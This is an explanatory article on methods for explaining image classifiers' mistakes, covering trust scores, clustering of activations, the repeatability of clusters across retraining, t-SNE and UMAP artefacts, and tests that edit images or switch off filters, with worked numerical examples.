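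On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the trust score gave little or no improvement over confidence, and Jiang and colleagues call CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". They computed the trust score from the class scores, from the layer before them, and from that layer reduced to 20 dimensions, with similar results. Their abstract's claim that the trust score consistently outperforms confidence therefore doesn't apply to these image classifiers.

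Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a low trust score means the network's prediction differs from that of the best possible classifier. But even that classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous pictures. If a house number is cropped so that two digits are equally visible, the network may predict the more probable digit with a high trust score and still be wrong.

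A test with many more networks came from software engineering, where developers want to first label the pictures most likely to expose faults. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) trained 100 networks on each of several datasets. They compared simple scores based on the network's output with measures of surprise adequacy, which estimate how unusual a picture's activations are relative to those of the training pictures.

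One of these measures divides the distance from the new picture to the nearest training picture of the predicted class by the distance from that training picture to the nearest one of any other class. If a picture classified as a dog is 6 from the nearest training picture of a dog, and that training picture is 4 from the nearest one of another class, the surprise is 1.5. If the new picture were only 2 from the same training picture, the surprise would be 0.5.

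Another measure, closer to cluster cohesion, divides each class's training pictures into clusters with k-means. It then calculates how far the new picture lies from its cluster, giving less weight to directions in which the cluster varies more. A simpler version treats each class as one cluster.

Weiss and Tonella sorted the test pictures by each score and measured how early the errors came. A random order gets about 50%, and higher is better. A perfect order gets less than 100% because the errors can't all come first. If 30% of the pictures are misclassified, the maximum is 85%. The last column covers both ordinary test pictures and corrupted ones, such as noisy or blurred pictures.

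| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted pictures added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| Ratio of distances | 92.5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 57.9% |
| Distance from the class | 89.9% | 64.3% | 56.1% | 53.0% |
| Distance from a cluster within the class | 79.9% | 56.2% | 51.4% | 48.9% |

Confidence did best in every column. The cluster measure did worst, and on CIFAR-10 it was hardly better than a random order. Dividing each class into clusters gave worse results than treating it as one group, possibly because the smaller groups gave less reliable estimates of how the activations vary. The distance measures were also much slower than confidence. On MNIST, the ratio of distances took 1,060 seconds on average, and confidence took about one.

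These results are strong evidence against using the distance measures in place of confidence. Each ranking used only one score, so the results don't rule out that combining the measures with confidence would work better than confidence alone.

The choice of test pictures can also favour one kind of score. An earlier study used pictures altered to fool the network, and Weiss and Tonella argue that this gives output-based scores an unfair advantage. Most attacks change a picture just enough to alter the answer, so the original class often keeps a high probability and the network's confidence stays low. Weiss and Tonella used corrupted pictures instead, and confidence still did better.

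Separate groups of researchers had tested their scores on different tasks, either detecting errors on ordinary pictures or detecting unfamiliar pictures. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) introduces a benchmark, FD-Shifts, that compares scores from these groups on the same range of failures. The paper recommends a measure called AURC, which is the error rate among the answers left after the system withholds its least certain ones, averaged over every possible number withheld.

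AURC can favour a different system from AUROC because it also depends on the network's error rate. If two networks both have an AUROC of 0.90 but error rates of 5% and 20%, the first leaves a user with far fewer wrong answers. This matters for methods like LaSeNN that change the network's answers as well as estimate their reliability.

*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes a model that combines the network's class probabilities with the picture's similarity to its nearest training pictures in every class. A fair control would be the same kind of model trained on the class probabilities alone. Without it, any improvement over raw confidence could come from better use of the other classes' probabilities rather than from the neighbours. Prediction depth and MACS, which draw on several layers, need the same control.

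### More accurate networks with looser classes

In a study of more than 500 networks, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021, *Intraclass clustering*) found evidence against the idea that more accurate networks have tighter classes. We would expect them to if tight classes led to correct answers. They varied eight aspects of the networks and their training, including depth, width and learning rate. Almost all the networks fitted their training pictures nearly perfectly, so the differences in accuracy appeared on new pictures.

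Some of the networks learned from only the 20 broad class labels of CIFAR-100. Each broad class contains five narrower ones. The class "flowers", for example, consists of orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer then used silhouettes to measure how well the activations separated each narrower class from the others in its broad class, such as orchids from the other flowers.

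Networks that kept these hidden subclasses apart tended to be more accurate. The researchers measured how closely the rankings by separation and by accuracy agreed using Kendall's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The coefficient averaged 0.70 across comparisons of networks that differed in one setting at a time, which means the network with better-separated subclasses was also more accurate in roughly 85% of the pairs.

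Two other measures, which needed no subclass labels, compared the spread of activations within a class with the spread over all the training pictures. Both correlated with accuracy, with a coefficient of 0.73, so more accurate networks had looser classes relative to the overall spread.

These results are correlations. Training on altered copies of the pictures, for example, might improve accuracy for one reason and separate the subclasses for another. The result also depends on the layer, because the spread within classes generally rose through the network but fell sharply in the penultimate layer. An analyst who looked only at the penultimate layer could find compact classes even if earlier layers keep the subclasses apart.

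A narrow class can form a tight cluster even when the broader category is spread out. Orchids, for example, can lie close to other orchids while flowers as a whole are scattered. This scatter would lower a single cohesion score for "flowers", even though it is associated with higher accuracy.

### Newer measures of the representation

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to an image's activations and tried to reconstruct the image from the result. The image's representation size is the farthest its activations could move while still allowing an accurate reconstruction. This is a different measure from the image's closeness to other images.

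In the network VGG19, correctly classified ImageNet pictures had larger representation sizes than misclassified ones, especially in later layers. But each group had only eight pictures, and the misclassified ones were extreme cases whose true label was not among the network's top five answers. The groups may also have differed in other ways that affect both reconstruction and classification, such as how cluttered the pictures were. A large representation size doesn't imply a loose cluster, because it describes the region around one picture's activations, not the distances between pictures.

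Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Is Class Signal Clustered or Routed*, directly tested the effect of tightening clusters, using network weights rather than activations. Their system turns each picture into the weights of a small network that reproduces the picture's pixels. A second network, the reader, then classifies the picture from those weights. The researchers expected that if classification depended on clusters in the weights, moving same-class pictures' weights closer together would help the reader classify them.

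On average, 23.75% of a picture's five nearest neighbours belonged to its class in the 12 versions of the system without this extra pressure, compared with 25.70% in the four versions with it. The reader's accuracy nevertheless fell from 61.65% to 59.24%. The rise in same-class neighbours was not reliable, since it almost disappeared in a matched comparison that repeated the training, but accuracy fell there too.

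Inside the classifier, the share of an image's neighbours that came from the same class rose from around 25% at the input to over 50% in the late layers. This share closely followed accuracy only in the late layers.

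## Whether the same clusters appear again

Training a network twice on the same pictures produces two networks with different weights, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the pictures in random order. The two networks tend to be about equally accurate. If a misclassified cat is clustered with dogs on grass in one network and with dogs on sofas in the other, at least one of the clusters is a poor explanation of the mistake.

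In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) tested whether the same clusters appear again when a network is retrained. They didn't study misclassified pictures, but their results matter for any explanation that relies on a picture's cluster.

### Recovering subclasses that the labels omit

Nguyen and Kornblith used BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into broad classes such as "boat", "ball" and "bear". In their versions, each broad class has four subclasses. They trained networks on the broad labels only and recorded the networks' activations on validation images at many layers. They then clustered the activations within each broad class using Ward's hierarchical method and checked whether the clusters matched the four subclasses.

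They scored the match with purity and with adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information, MI, measures how much a picture's cluster reveals about its subclass:

MI = Σ P(cluster, subclass) × log( P(cluster, subclass) / (P(cluster) × P(subclass)) )

AMI = (MI − chance) / (maximum − chance)

The chance level is the average mutual information (MI) between random groupings with the same group sizes. The maximum is usually the average of each grouping's MI with itself. An adjusted MI (AMI) of 0 therefore means that the two groupings agree no more than random ones would on average, and an AMI of 1 means that they match perfectly.

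Suppose a broad class contains 100 tennis balls and 100 golf balls. One cluster has 75 tennis balls and 25 golf balls, and the other has the reverse. The purity is 0.75. With natural logarithms, the mutual information (MI) is 0.131, the MI expected by chance is about 0.003, and the maximum is 0.693, so the adjusted mutual information (AMI) is only 0.19.

The natural subclasses were hard to recover. In a preliminary test on the penultimate layer of VGG-16, Ward's method gave purities between 0.36 and 0.38, compared with the 0.25 that would come from putting all the pictures in one cluster. If the test used four clusters for the 200 validation pictures in each broad class, four random groups of equal size would average about 0.31.

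The clusters improved greatly when Nguyen and Kornblith assigned the subclasses to broad classes at random, so that unrelated things shared a label. They suggest that a network can recognise a natural broad class by features that its subclasses share, but has to learn separate features for subclasses that have little in common. However, ResNet-50's accuracy on the broad labels fell from 92.2% with the natural classes to 88.3% with the shuffled ones.

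Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found the same contrast. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five unrelated pairs, such as cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its last-layer representations showed neural collapse. The little variation that remained within each pair still separated the two original classes. Clustering recovered these classes so well that a simple classifier trained on the recovered labels reached 93% accuracy on all ten. Within CIFAR-100's natural broad classes, however, bicycles stayed mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. The separation appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG.

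Both studies are discouraging for the use of clustering to explain errors, because networks often confuse things that look alike, and clustering is worst at separating similar subclasses.

The best layer to cluster also depended on the network. In Nguyen and Kornblith's tests, ResNet-50's clusters generally matched the subclasses best near the end of the network, while VGG-16's matched best at the first of its three fully connected layers. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made an earlier layer of VGG-16 the best match but did not raise its highest AMI.

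Vision transformers' highest AMI was lower than ResNet-50's, and on the shuffled classes they also did worse than VGG-16. Nguyen and Kornblith say the ResNets performed similarly to the transformers, but they report accuracies of 81.3% for the transformer and 92.2% for ResNet-50 on the natural version of the 13 broad classes. The transformer's clusters may be weaker because it was poorly trained on a fairly small collection, not because of its architecture.

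A layer can also contain information about the subclasses even when its clusters match them poorly. Nguyen and Kornblith trained linear classifiers to predict the subclass from each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while the match between clusters and subclasses went up and down.

### Equally good clusters with different members

To compare training runs, Nguyen and Kornblith used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two groupings of the same pictures. It counts the pairs of pictures that share a cluster in both groupings and corrects for chance:

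ARI = (pairs together in both − expected) / (maximum − expected)

The expected number is the average for random groupings with the same cluster sizes. The maximum is the average of the two groupings' counts of pairs that share a cluster. The score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

In the example of the balls, suppose a second training run also produces clusters with 75 balls of one kind and 25 of the other, but misplaces different balls. Each run puts 9,900 of the 19,900 possible pairs in the same cluster. Both runs put the same 4,900 pairs together, close to the 4,925 expected by chance. The ARI is (4,900 − 4,925) / (9,900 − 4,925), or about −0.005. The runs have the same purity and the same AMI, but knowing that two balls share a cluster in one run doesn't help predict whether they share one in the other.

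Nguyen and Kornblith found a similar pattern in real networks. Three runs of VGG-16 that differed only in their random seed had almost the same AMI at every layer, but the ARI between their clusters was low at most layers. ResNet-50 gave similar results. Ward's method always produces the same clusters from the same vectors, so the differences came from training. Clusters from different runs matched much better in the last few layers of networks trained on the shuffled classes, where the subclasses were also well separated.

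With the natural classes, VGG-16's clusters reappeared most consistently at the first convolutional layer, but they matched the subclasses poorly there. Clusters can therefore reappear reliably without corresponding to a meaningful kind of picture.

Retraining is most informative about a single error when the error reappears. If five retrained networks all misclassify the same cat as a dog, but the cat is clustered with different images each time, the other images in any one cluster are unlikely to explain the error. If the cat is misclassified only in the networks that group it with dogs on grass, that grouping becomes a more plausible explanation. If the error appears in only one network, the cluster might reflect something peculiar to that network, and retraining can't rule this out.

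### Errors that gather in a group by chance

A cluster can also seem to explain errors when it has more of them only by chance. Suppose a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 pictures, and someone divides the pictures at random into 100 groups of 100. The average group has five errors. The probability that a particular group has 11 or more is about 1.1%, so about one of the 100 groups should have more than twice the average, and the probability that at least one does is about two in three.

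Someone who looks at the 11 errors will probably find something they share, even though the group was random. If eight of the animals are standing on grass, for example, "the network fails on animals on grass" will sound like a discovery.

The remedy is to choose the cluster using half of the pictures and test it on the other half. The analyst clusters the first 5,000 pictures, chooses the group with the most errors, writes down its description and fixes the centroids, and only then assigns the other 5,000 pictures to their nearest centroids. If about 100 of these fall in the chosen group and its earlier errors were luck, the classifier should get about five of them wrong, and the chance of 11 or more errors is only about 1%. If the group's true error rate is 11%, the classifier should get about 11 wrong.

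The description needs a separate test on all the animals on grass in the second half, like the one Plumb and colleagues ran for the tench. If the cluster passes and the description fails, the network does badly in that region, but the analyst has described it wrongly.

Near-duplicates, such as two X-rays of one patient, have to stay in the same half, or the test pictures won't be new. Small groups are hard to confirm because a few test pictures can easily miss a high error rate. For example, a group with 20 test pictures and a true error rate of 15% would have one error or none about 18% of the time. A successful test shows that the group predicts this network's errors on similar pictures, but not that the cluster would appear again if the network were retrained.

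### Choosing the number of clusters and the distance

More clusters mean smaller groups, and small groups have more extreme error rates. If someone divides the same 10,000 pictures at random into 1,000 groups of ten, about 11 groups should have an error rate of 30% or more, six times the average.

The usual ways of choosing the number of clusters can also mislead. HUDD's rule, which adds clusters until the spread within them stops falling sharply, is a form of the elbow method. But the spread can stop falling sharply even when there are no clusters. If points are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line into two, three, four and five equal parts reduces the average squared distance between a point and the centre of its part to 25%, 11%, 6% and 4% of the original value. A plot of these values bends at two or three parts, although no cut is more natural than another. In *Stop using the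 elbow criterion for k-means*, Schubert (2022) argues that reviewers should reject conclusions based on this method.

Groupings also tend to become less repeatable as the number of clusters grows. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) reports this for models of cells in the mouse visual cortex. The researchers fitted Gaussian mixtures with 5 to 60 clusters to the same vectors, changing only the random starting point, and agreement between the groupings fell as they added clusters. Agreement was even lower when the vectors came from separately trained models.

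The distance measure can determine which group a picture joins. Suppose a misclassified picture is at (2, 1), the cats' centroid is at (6, 3) and the dogs' is at (1, 2). By straight-line distance, the picture is closer to the dogs' centroid (1.4) than to the cats' (4.5). By angle, it is closer to the cats' centroid, which lies in exactly the same direction from the origin, while the dogs' is 37 degrees away. HUDD uses straight-line distances, and deep k-nearest neighbours uses angles. Nguyen and Kornblith scaled every vector to length 1, which makes the two measures rank neighbours identically, and found that the scaling improved the match with the subclasses.

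Distances between pictures can also become more alike, relative to their average, as the number of activations grows. If every activation varies independently, following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the distances between random pairs of pictures have a standard deviation of about 52% of their average with two activations. With 2,048, the number in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, this falls to 1.6%, so every picture is almost equally far from every other.

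Suppose two groups of such pictures have centres 10 apart. Their positions along the line joining the centres separate them almost perfectly, because the gap is ten times the standard deviation in that direction. But the average distance is about 64.0 within a group and 64.8 between groups, so the average silhouette is only about 0.01. Two real groups can therefore have a low silhouette. The effect is weaker for real activations because they depend on one another, but a silhouette from a long vector still isn't comparable with one from a two-dimensional plot.

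### False groups in t-SNE and UMAP plots

Analysts often shorten long vectors with UMAP or with t-SNE, which also tries to keep near neighbours together. t-SNE first converts the distance d_ij between pictures i and j into a probability that i would choose j as a neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

The program sets σ_i from the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each picture. It then arranges the points on a plane so that their neighbour probabilities there are similar to the original ones.

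Adding the same number to every squared distance doesn't change t-SNE's probabilities, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction that defines them by the same factor. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within groups and 9 between them. The distances are then 1 and 3, and the silhouette is 0.67. If we add 1,000 to each squared distance, the distances become 31.64 and 31.76 and the silhouette falls to 0.004, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots.

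In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) used this property to prove that a plot with a perfect silhouette of 1 can come from data whose silhouette is as close to 0 as one likes. The order of each picture's neighbours is the same in both cases, so the groups in such a plot may be real, but the plot can't show how far apart they are. Bergam and colleagues also took points that were all equally far apart and produced strikingly different plots by changing the squared distances by at most 1%.

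These plots are especially likely to mislead about misclassified pictures, since many of those pictures lie between classes or far from all of them. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, used t-SNE to plot features from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Ambiguous pictures appeared inside neat, separate clusters. t-SNE also placed some photographs of textures, which belong to none of the ten classes, in the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles.

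Liu and colleagues traced the cause by simulating two overlapping groups of points and moving an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. The point's position on the plot jumped from one group to the other between 47% and 48% of the way across. An image of a cat whose representation is about halfway between the cats and the dogs can therefore appear deep among the dogs. A low perplexity also split the data into small groups that didn't exist.

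UMAP has similar weaknesses. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) shows it moving outliers into nearby clusters, where they can no longer be recognised as outliers. DBSCAN, if used afterwards to leave such points unclustered, may then assign them to clusters. *UMAP* (2018), which introduced the method, warns that it can find structure in noise, especially in small samples.

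Repeating the analysis shows how much a grouping depends on these choices. *One note in three* (2026), a study of text produced by AI medical scribes, changed only UMAP's random seed and got 17, 20 and 21 clusters, with adjusted Rand indices between 0.67 and 0.81. Across 24 combinations of settings, the number of clusters ranged from 17 to 54, and one group of 111 items about allergies and medication stayed whole in only one combination. An analyst can also check whether a misclassified picture's neighbours on the plot are among its nearest neighbours in the original vectors.

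### Comparing with an untrained network

Some clusters exist before the network is trained. Suppose a unit has random weights of 0.7 for red, −0.4 for green and 0.2 for blue. A bright red patch gives it an activation of 0.7 and a bright blue patch gives 0.2, so the unit already separates the two colours. In the cluster-path experiment with coloured patches on cats and dogs, the separation at the first clustered layer might also have appeared in an untrained network.

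A researcher can test whether the clusters depend on training by running the same pictures through a network with the same structure but random weights, then clustering the same layer. If the trained network's clusters separate warm backgrounds from cool ones with a purity of 0.80, and the untrained network's clusters reach 0.78, the separation is poor evidence that training taught the network about backgrounds. The trained network may still use the background, but the clusters don't show that it does. Error rates can be compared in the same way. If the trained network's mistakes are just as concentrated in the untrained network's clusters as in its own, the clusters reflect which pictures are hard more than how the trained network processes them.

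Untrained networks can do well in comparisons of this kind. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared the activations of convolutional networks with human brain scans. In the early visual areas, an untrained network matched the scans better than networks trained with any of the learning rules tested. Without the untrained network as a baseline, the trained networks' match would have looked like a result of learning.

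### Simple features dominate the distances

Clusters can follow the wrong feature even when they reappear and depend on training. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two independent facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one number, and the hard fact was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new lists, so both facts mattered equally to their answers.

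The activations didn't reflect the two facts equally. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy fact accounted for over 50% of the variation in the penultimate layer and the hard fact for only about 5%. If each fact shifts the activations in its own direction, lists that differ only in the easy fact are about three times as far apart as lists that differ only in the hard one. When the researchers plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, they saw two clean clusters that followed the easy fact alone. Someone who looked only at that plot would conclude that the network ignored the hard fact.

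This is partly because the networks learned the easy fact first. Training on the hard fact first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. There are also more ways to compute a complicated feature than a simple one, and these can produce different patterns of activation. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less of the variation than equally difficult features present in 50%.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict for images. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of a computer-generated object. Plain convolutional networks represented colour, the easiest feature, most strongly, as expected. ResNets also learned colour first, but represented shape most strongly. When each picture contained three objects, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

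These biases may contribute to the low agreement between retrained networks. In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues found that networks that had learned the same hard tasks, and were trained only on hard features, could look less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features. They compared the overall pattern of distances, not clusters, so the link to Nguyen and Kornblith's results is only a possibility.

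Clusters can follow one feature, such as background colour, while the mistakes come from another, such as the shape of a cat's ears. The misclassified cats would then be spread over all the clusters, each with an ordinary error rate, or would gather in one for an unrelated reason. Testing on a second half of the data would expose a useless cluster, but it wouldn't show that ear shape was causing the mistakes.

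Removing the strongest directions before clustering can help. In the 2024 experiments, keeping only the top two directions preserved the easy fact perfectly but left the hard one at chance. Dropping the top directions harmed the easy fact more than the hard one. An analyst could cluster the activations with and without the strongest directions and compare the groups, but could not know in advance how many directions to remove.

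## Testing an explanation by changing the image or the network

If the misclassified cats in a cluster are all on grass, researchers can test whether the grass caused the mistakes by changing the grass and checking whether the network's answer changes as the explanation predicts. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested a planted cue this way by randomising the colours of the patches on cats and dogs.

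### What the test requires

Suppose the explanation is that a network classified a cat as a dog because of the grass behind it. This implies at least three predictions:

1. Replacing the grass with carpet should raise the score for "cat" relative to "dog".
2. Putting grass behind other cats should lower it.
3. Replacing the grass with different grass should have little effect.

The third prediction is a control, because pasting in a new background may disturb the network whatever the background shows. Alavi (2026) argues for this kind of control in *Peel, Don't Whack*. One version of Alavi's method, PEEL, compares pictures that a network gets wrong or is unsure about with pictures that it classifies correctly and confidently. Software proposes differences in the surroundings and edits the pictures to test them. Because both sets start with extreme scores, any large edit tends to move those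 scores, so the effect of an edit has to be compared with that of another edit of the same type.

PEEL measures how much the scores change as well as whether the answer changes, because a cue can affect the score without changing the answer. Suppose a positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The animal's shape adds 3 for a cat, and the background and the collar each add or subtract 2. A collarless cat on a carpet scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. Changing either the background or the collar alone lowers the score to 3, and the answer is still "cat". Changing both lowers it to −1, and the answer becomes "dog". Someone who changed one cue at a time and looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that neither cue mattered.

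The example also shows that when an edit corrects an error, it identifies one thing the error depended on, but there may be others. The cat with a score of −1 is misclassified, and changing either the background or the collar would correct it.

Researchers can also change the network's activations and leave the picture alone. In activation patching, they copy an activation from the network's run on one picture into its run on another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes this for a vision transformer trained to count objects. The first picture contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained one object. Copying a middle-layer activation for one of the first picture's objects into the run on the second picture changed the answer from 1 to 2. The copied activation must therefore have carried information about the total count, which the later layers used.

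### A baseball and a grey whale

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used a map of activations to predict which objects would mislead InceptionV1, an ImageNet network. They built the map as follows:

1. They ran one million training pictures through the network and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each.
2. They arranged the vectors on a plane with UMAP.
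3. They laid a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell.
4. For each average, they generated a picture that would produce similar activations.
5. They estimated how much each average supported each class, by multiplying every activation by the rate at which the class score rises with it and adding up the results.

The cells resemble clusters, except that a grid sets their borders. Carter and colleagues also tried k-means and DBSCAN, but judged the generated pictures worse and harder to interpret.

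They then compared pairs of classes. Among the activations that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", one generated picture looked like both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. This suggested that a baseball would push the network towards "shark". Adding a small baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and adding a larger one changed it to "baseball".

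To see how reliable such changes were, they tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training pictures of the original class. The answer changed to the intended class in about two in five pictures. The rate rose to about one in two when they chose the best corner and the most effective size for each picture, though picking the best of several attempts would raise the rate for almost any patch. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the patch didn't work just by covering part of the whale.

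The noise patch is a useful control, but it can't show that the stitching matters. An orange of the same size would test that better, because it is also a round object that doesn't belong in the picture.

Carter and colleagues say that not every comparison of classes reveals a patch like this, and that some of the generated pictures suggest patches that don't work. They tested only one network. The map also depends on the pictures sampled, the settings of UMAP or t-SNE, and the size of the grid. Maps of two slightly different networks are hard to compare, so it would be difficult to check whether the same feature appears after retraining.

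The baseball test confirms a prediction about the network, but it doesn't explain the network's ordinary mistakes. When the network misclassifies a grey whale as a shark in an unedited photograph, there is almost certainly no baseball next to the whale. The same feature might respond to something else in that photograph, but that would need a separate test.

### Finding the filters behind an error

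Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, started from actual errors. They described each misclassified picture by the filters to which its loss was most sensitive. (A filter is the set of weights that computes one channel.) For filter k, they averaged the size of the loss's gradient over the filter's weights. They then compared this average, s_k, with its usual value:

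saliency of filter k = (s_k − μ_k) / σ_k

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of s_k over the validation pictures. If μ_k is 0.02, σ_k is 0.01, and the filter's average for one picture is 0.05, the filter's saliency for that picture is 3. The saliencies of all the filters form the picture's profile.

When profiles were compared by the angle between them, the nearest neighbours of a misclassified picture were mostly errors involving the same two classes, with either one mistaken for the other. For example, the neighbours of a Great Pyrenees that the network called a kuvasz, a similar white dog, were other Great Pyrenees called kuvasz and kuvasz called Great Pyrenees. In a group of beagles and basset hounds that the network mistook for each other, the photographs were taken from above or left out the legs, whose length is a major difference between the breeds.

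Some of this agreement follows from the definition. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to each class score is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the true class. If the network is almost certain that a Great Pyrenees is a kuvasz, the gradient is about −1 for "Great Pyrenees" and +1 for "kuvasz". The signs swap for the reverse mistake, but the profile uses only sizes, so the calculation starts with nearly the same numbers for both mistakes. The missing legs are more informative because the labels contain no information about legs, but this evidence comes from a few examples.

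Levin and colleagues also used the network's activations in a late layer to find neighbours for the same example pictures. These neighbours looked more alike in structure, but most were correctly classified. The comparison favours the profiles because they use the true label, but it still shows that pictures can be close in activation space without sharing a mistake.

To test whether the salient filters were responsible for the errors, Levin and colleagues switched them off for every ImageNet validation picture that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Switching off about 30 of the most salient filters corrected 12% of the errors, the most for any number they tried. Switching off random filters corrected errors at a much slower rate and never exceeded 12% with up to 100 off. Switching off the least salient filters corrected even fewer. With 100 filters off, confidence in the wrong class fell by up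 to 30% for salient filters and about 7% for random ones.

So the choice of filters mattered, but 88% of the errors remained. High saliency means only that the loss is sensitive to a filter, and the loss can also be sensitive to a filter that works well. When the researchers switched off the salient filters for correctly classified pictures, the network's confidence fell.

In a second experiment, the researchers adjusted the filters instead, using one training step on a single misclassified picture. Adjusting the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these pictures as adjusting the whole network. It also corrected more of each picture's ten nearest neighbours, drawn from misclassified pictures in a separate collection, than adjusting random or least salient filters did. They made the steps equally large for all three choices of filters, so the better result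 for the salient filters wasn't due to a larger change.

The corrected neighbours suggest that the errors had something in common, but what they shared could be simple. An adjustment that raises the score for "Great Pyrenees" whenever the score for "kuvasz" is close would correct many misclassified Great Pyrenees, but it would also cause some correctly classified kuvasz to be misclassified. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustments introduced new errors. Counting these by class would show whether the adjustment had only moved the boundary between the two breeds.

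Their most complete test concerns one photograph of a great white shark that the network misclassified as a killer whale. The pixels that most affected the salient filters included a seal and a boat. Covering the seal lowered the probability of "killer whale" but didn't correct the classification. Covering all the most salient areas did correct it, and covering other parts of the picture made the error worse. The researchers then pasted the seal and the boat into 40 other shark photographs. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by an average of 3.75%. The effect is small, but it appears both when the objects are removed and when they are added, which is good evidence that they contributed to this mistake.

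### Concepts that nobody removed

*Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2024) groups images by which of the network's units are on (activation above zero) and which are off. The distance between two images is the number of units whose states differ. For example, images with the states 1011 and 1001 are 1 apart, however strong the activations are.

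One reason to use these states is that, in networks built from simple on-off units of this kind, two pictures with identical states in all the later layers go through the same linear calculation. Few pictures match that closely, so Chang and colleagues relax the requirement. They take a picture's 5 to 10 nearest neighbours and select 9 to 15 units whose states are the same in all of them and least common in a contrasting set. All pictures with those states form a relaxed decision region, though they may go through different calculations.

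In networks trained only to tell cats from dogs, an average of 35% to 41% of the pictures in a region showed the same breed as the picture the region was built around. This was generally better than the alternatives tested.

To explain an error, the method uses pictures with the correct label as the contrasting set. One network classified a French bulldog as a Saluki, a slender hound. The selected units responded to legs, and Chang and colleagues concluded that the bulldog's long legs had caused the mistake. For other errors, they checked that the concept matched reasons for failure that people had recorded in the ImageNet-X collection. In one of these errors, a network had classified a close-up of fries in a frying pan as an ear.

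The main paper reports no intervention on these errors. Agreement with human annotators shows that people noticed the same trait, but it doesn't show that the network used it. The method may also find long legs whether or not they affected the classification, because if the bulldog's neighbours are mostly Salukis, the units that distinguish those neighbours from French bulldogs will tend to respond to whatever distinguishes the two breeds. Cropping out the legs, or switching off the selected units and running the rest of the network, would test the explanation directly.

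### Removing half of a layer

*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an older experiment that removed units from small convolutional networks to see how the networks' clusters changed. The networks were trained on handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. Removing a few units did little harm, so most of the results come from removing half of a layer.

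Removing half of the first layer in the network for Japanese characters reduced accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for one class but only 0.4 for another. The researchers then plotted each layer with UMAP and counted how many of each picture's six nearest neighbours on the plot belonged to its class. In the middle layers, the classes were about as well separated as before the removal. The newly misclassified pictures overlapped with other classes only in the output layer.

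The damage was in the first layer, but the clusters overlapped only in the last, the output layer. That layer contains the class scores, so overlap there shows little more than the errors themselves. The class that lost only 0.4 points no longer formed a single cluster in the damaged network, so a class can split up without many new errors.

Meyes and colleagues also found that a unit's importance doesn't follow from how strongly or selectively it responds. They add that removing a single unit can't show whether the unit itself matters or only belongs to an important path through the network. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between response and importance in networks that reconstruct images. Restoring the units that responded most clearly to speckle, a grainy noise, slightly worsened the results. Restoring 64 other units improved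 them, and 96.5% of that gain remained when the speckle-sensitive units were left noisy.

### When an edit works for another reason

Hiding part of a picture also adds something, such as a grey rectangle. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows an example in which covering any small part of a picture led convolutional networks to give a wrong answer. An analyst who covered only the suspected cue would have taken the wrong answer as confirmation that the cue mattered. Levin and colleagues compared their masks with masking random pixels outside the main object, which had no significant effect on confidence. But random pixels are probably more scattered than a seal or a boat, so masking a patch of the same shape elsewhere would be a stricter control.

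More realistic edits can show that an explanation is misnamed. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) tests a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. Software had named one of its features "tracks", but the edited pictures showed that the feature responded to a central view down a receding track rather than to rails in general.

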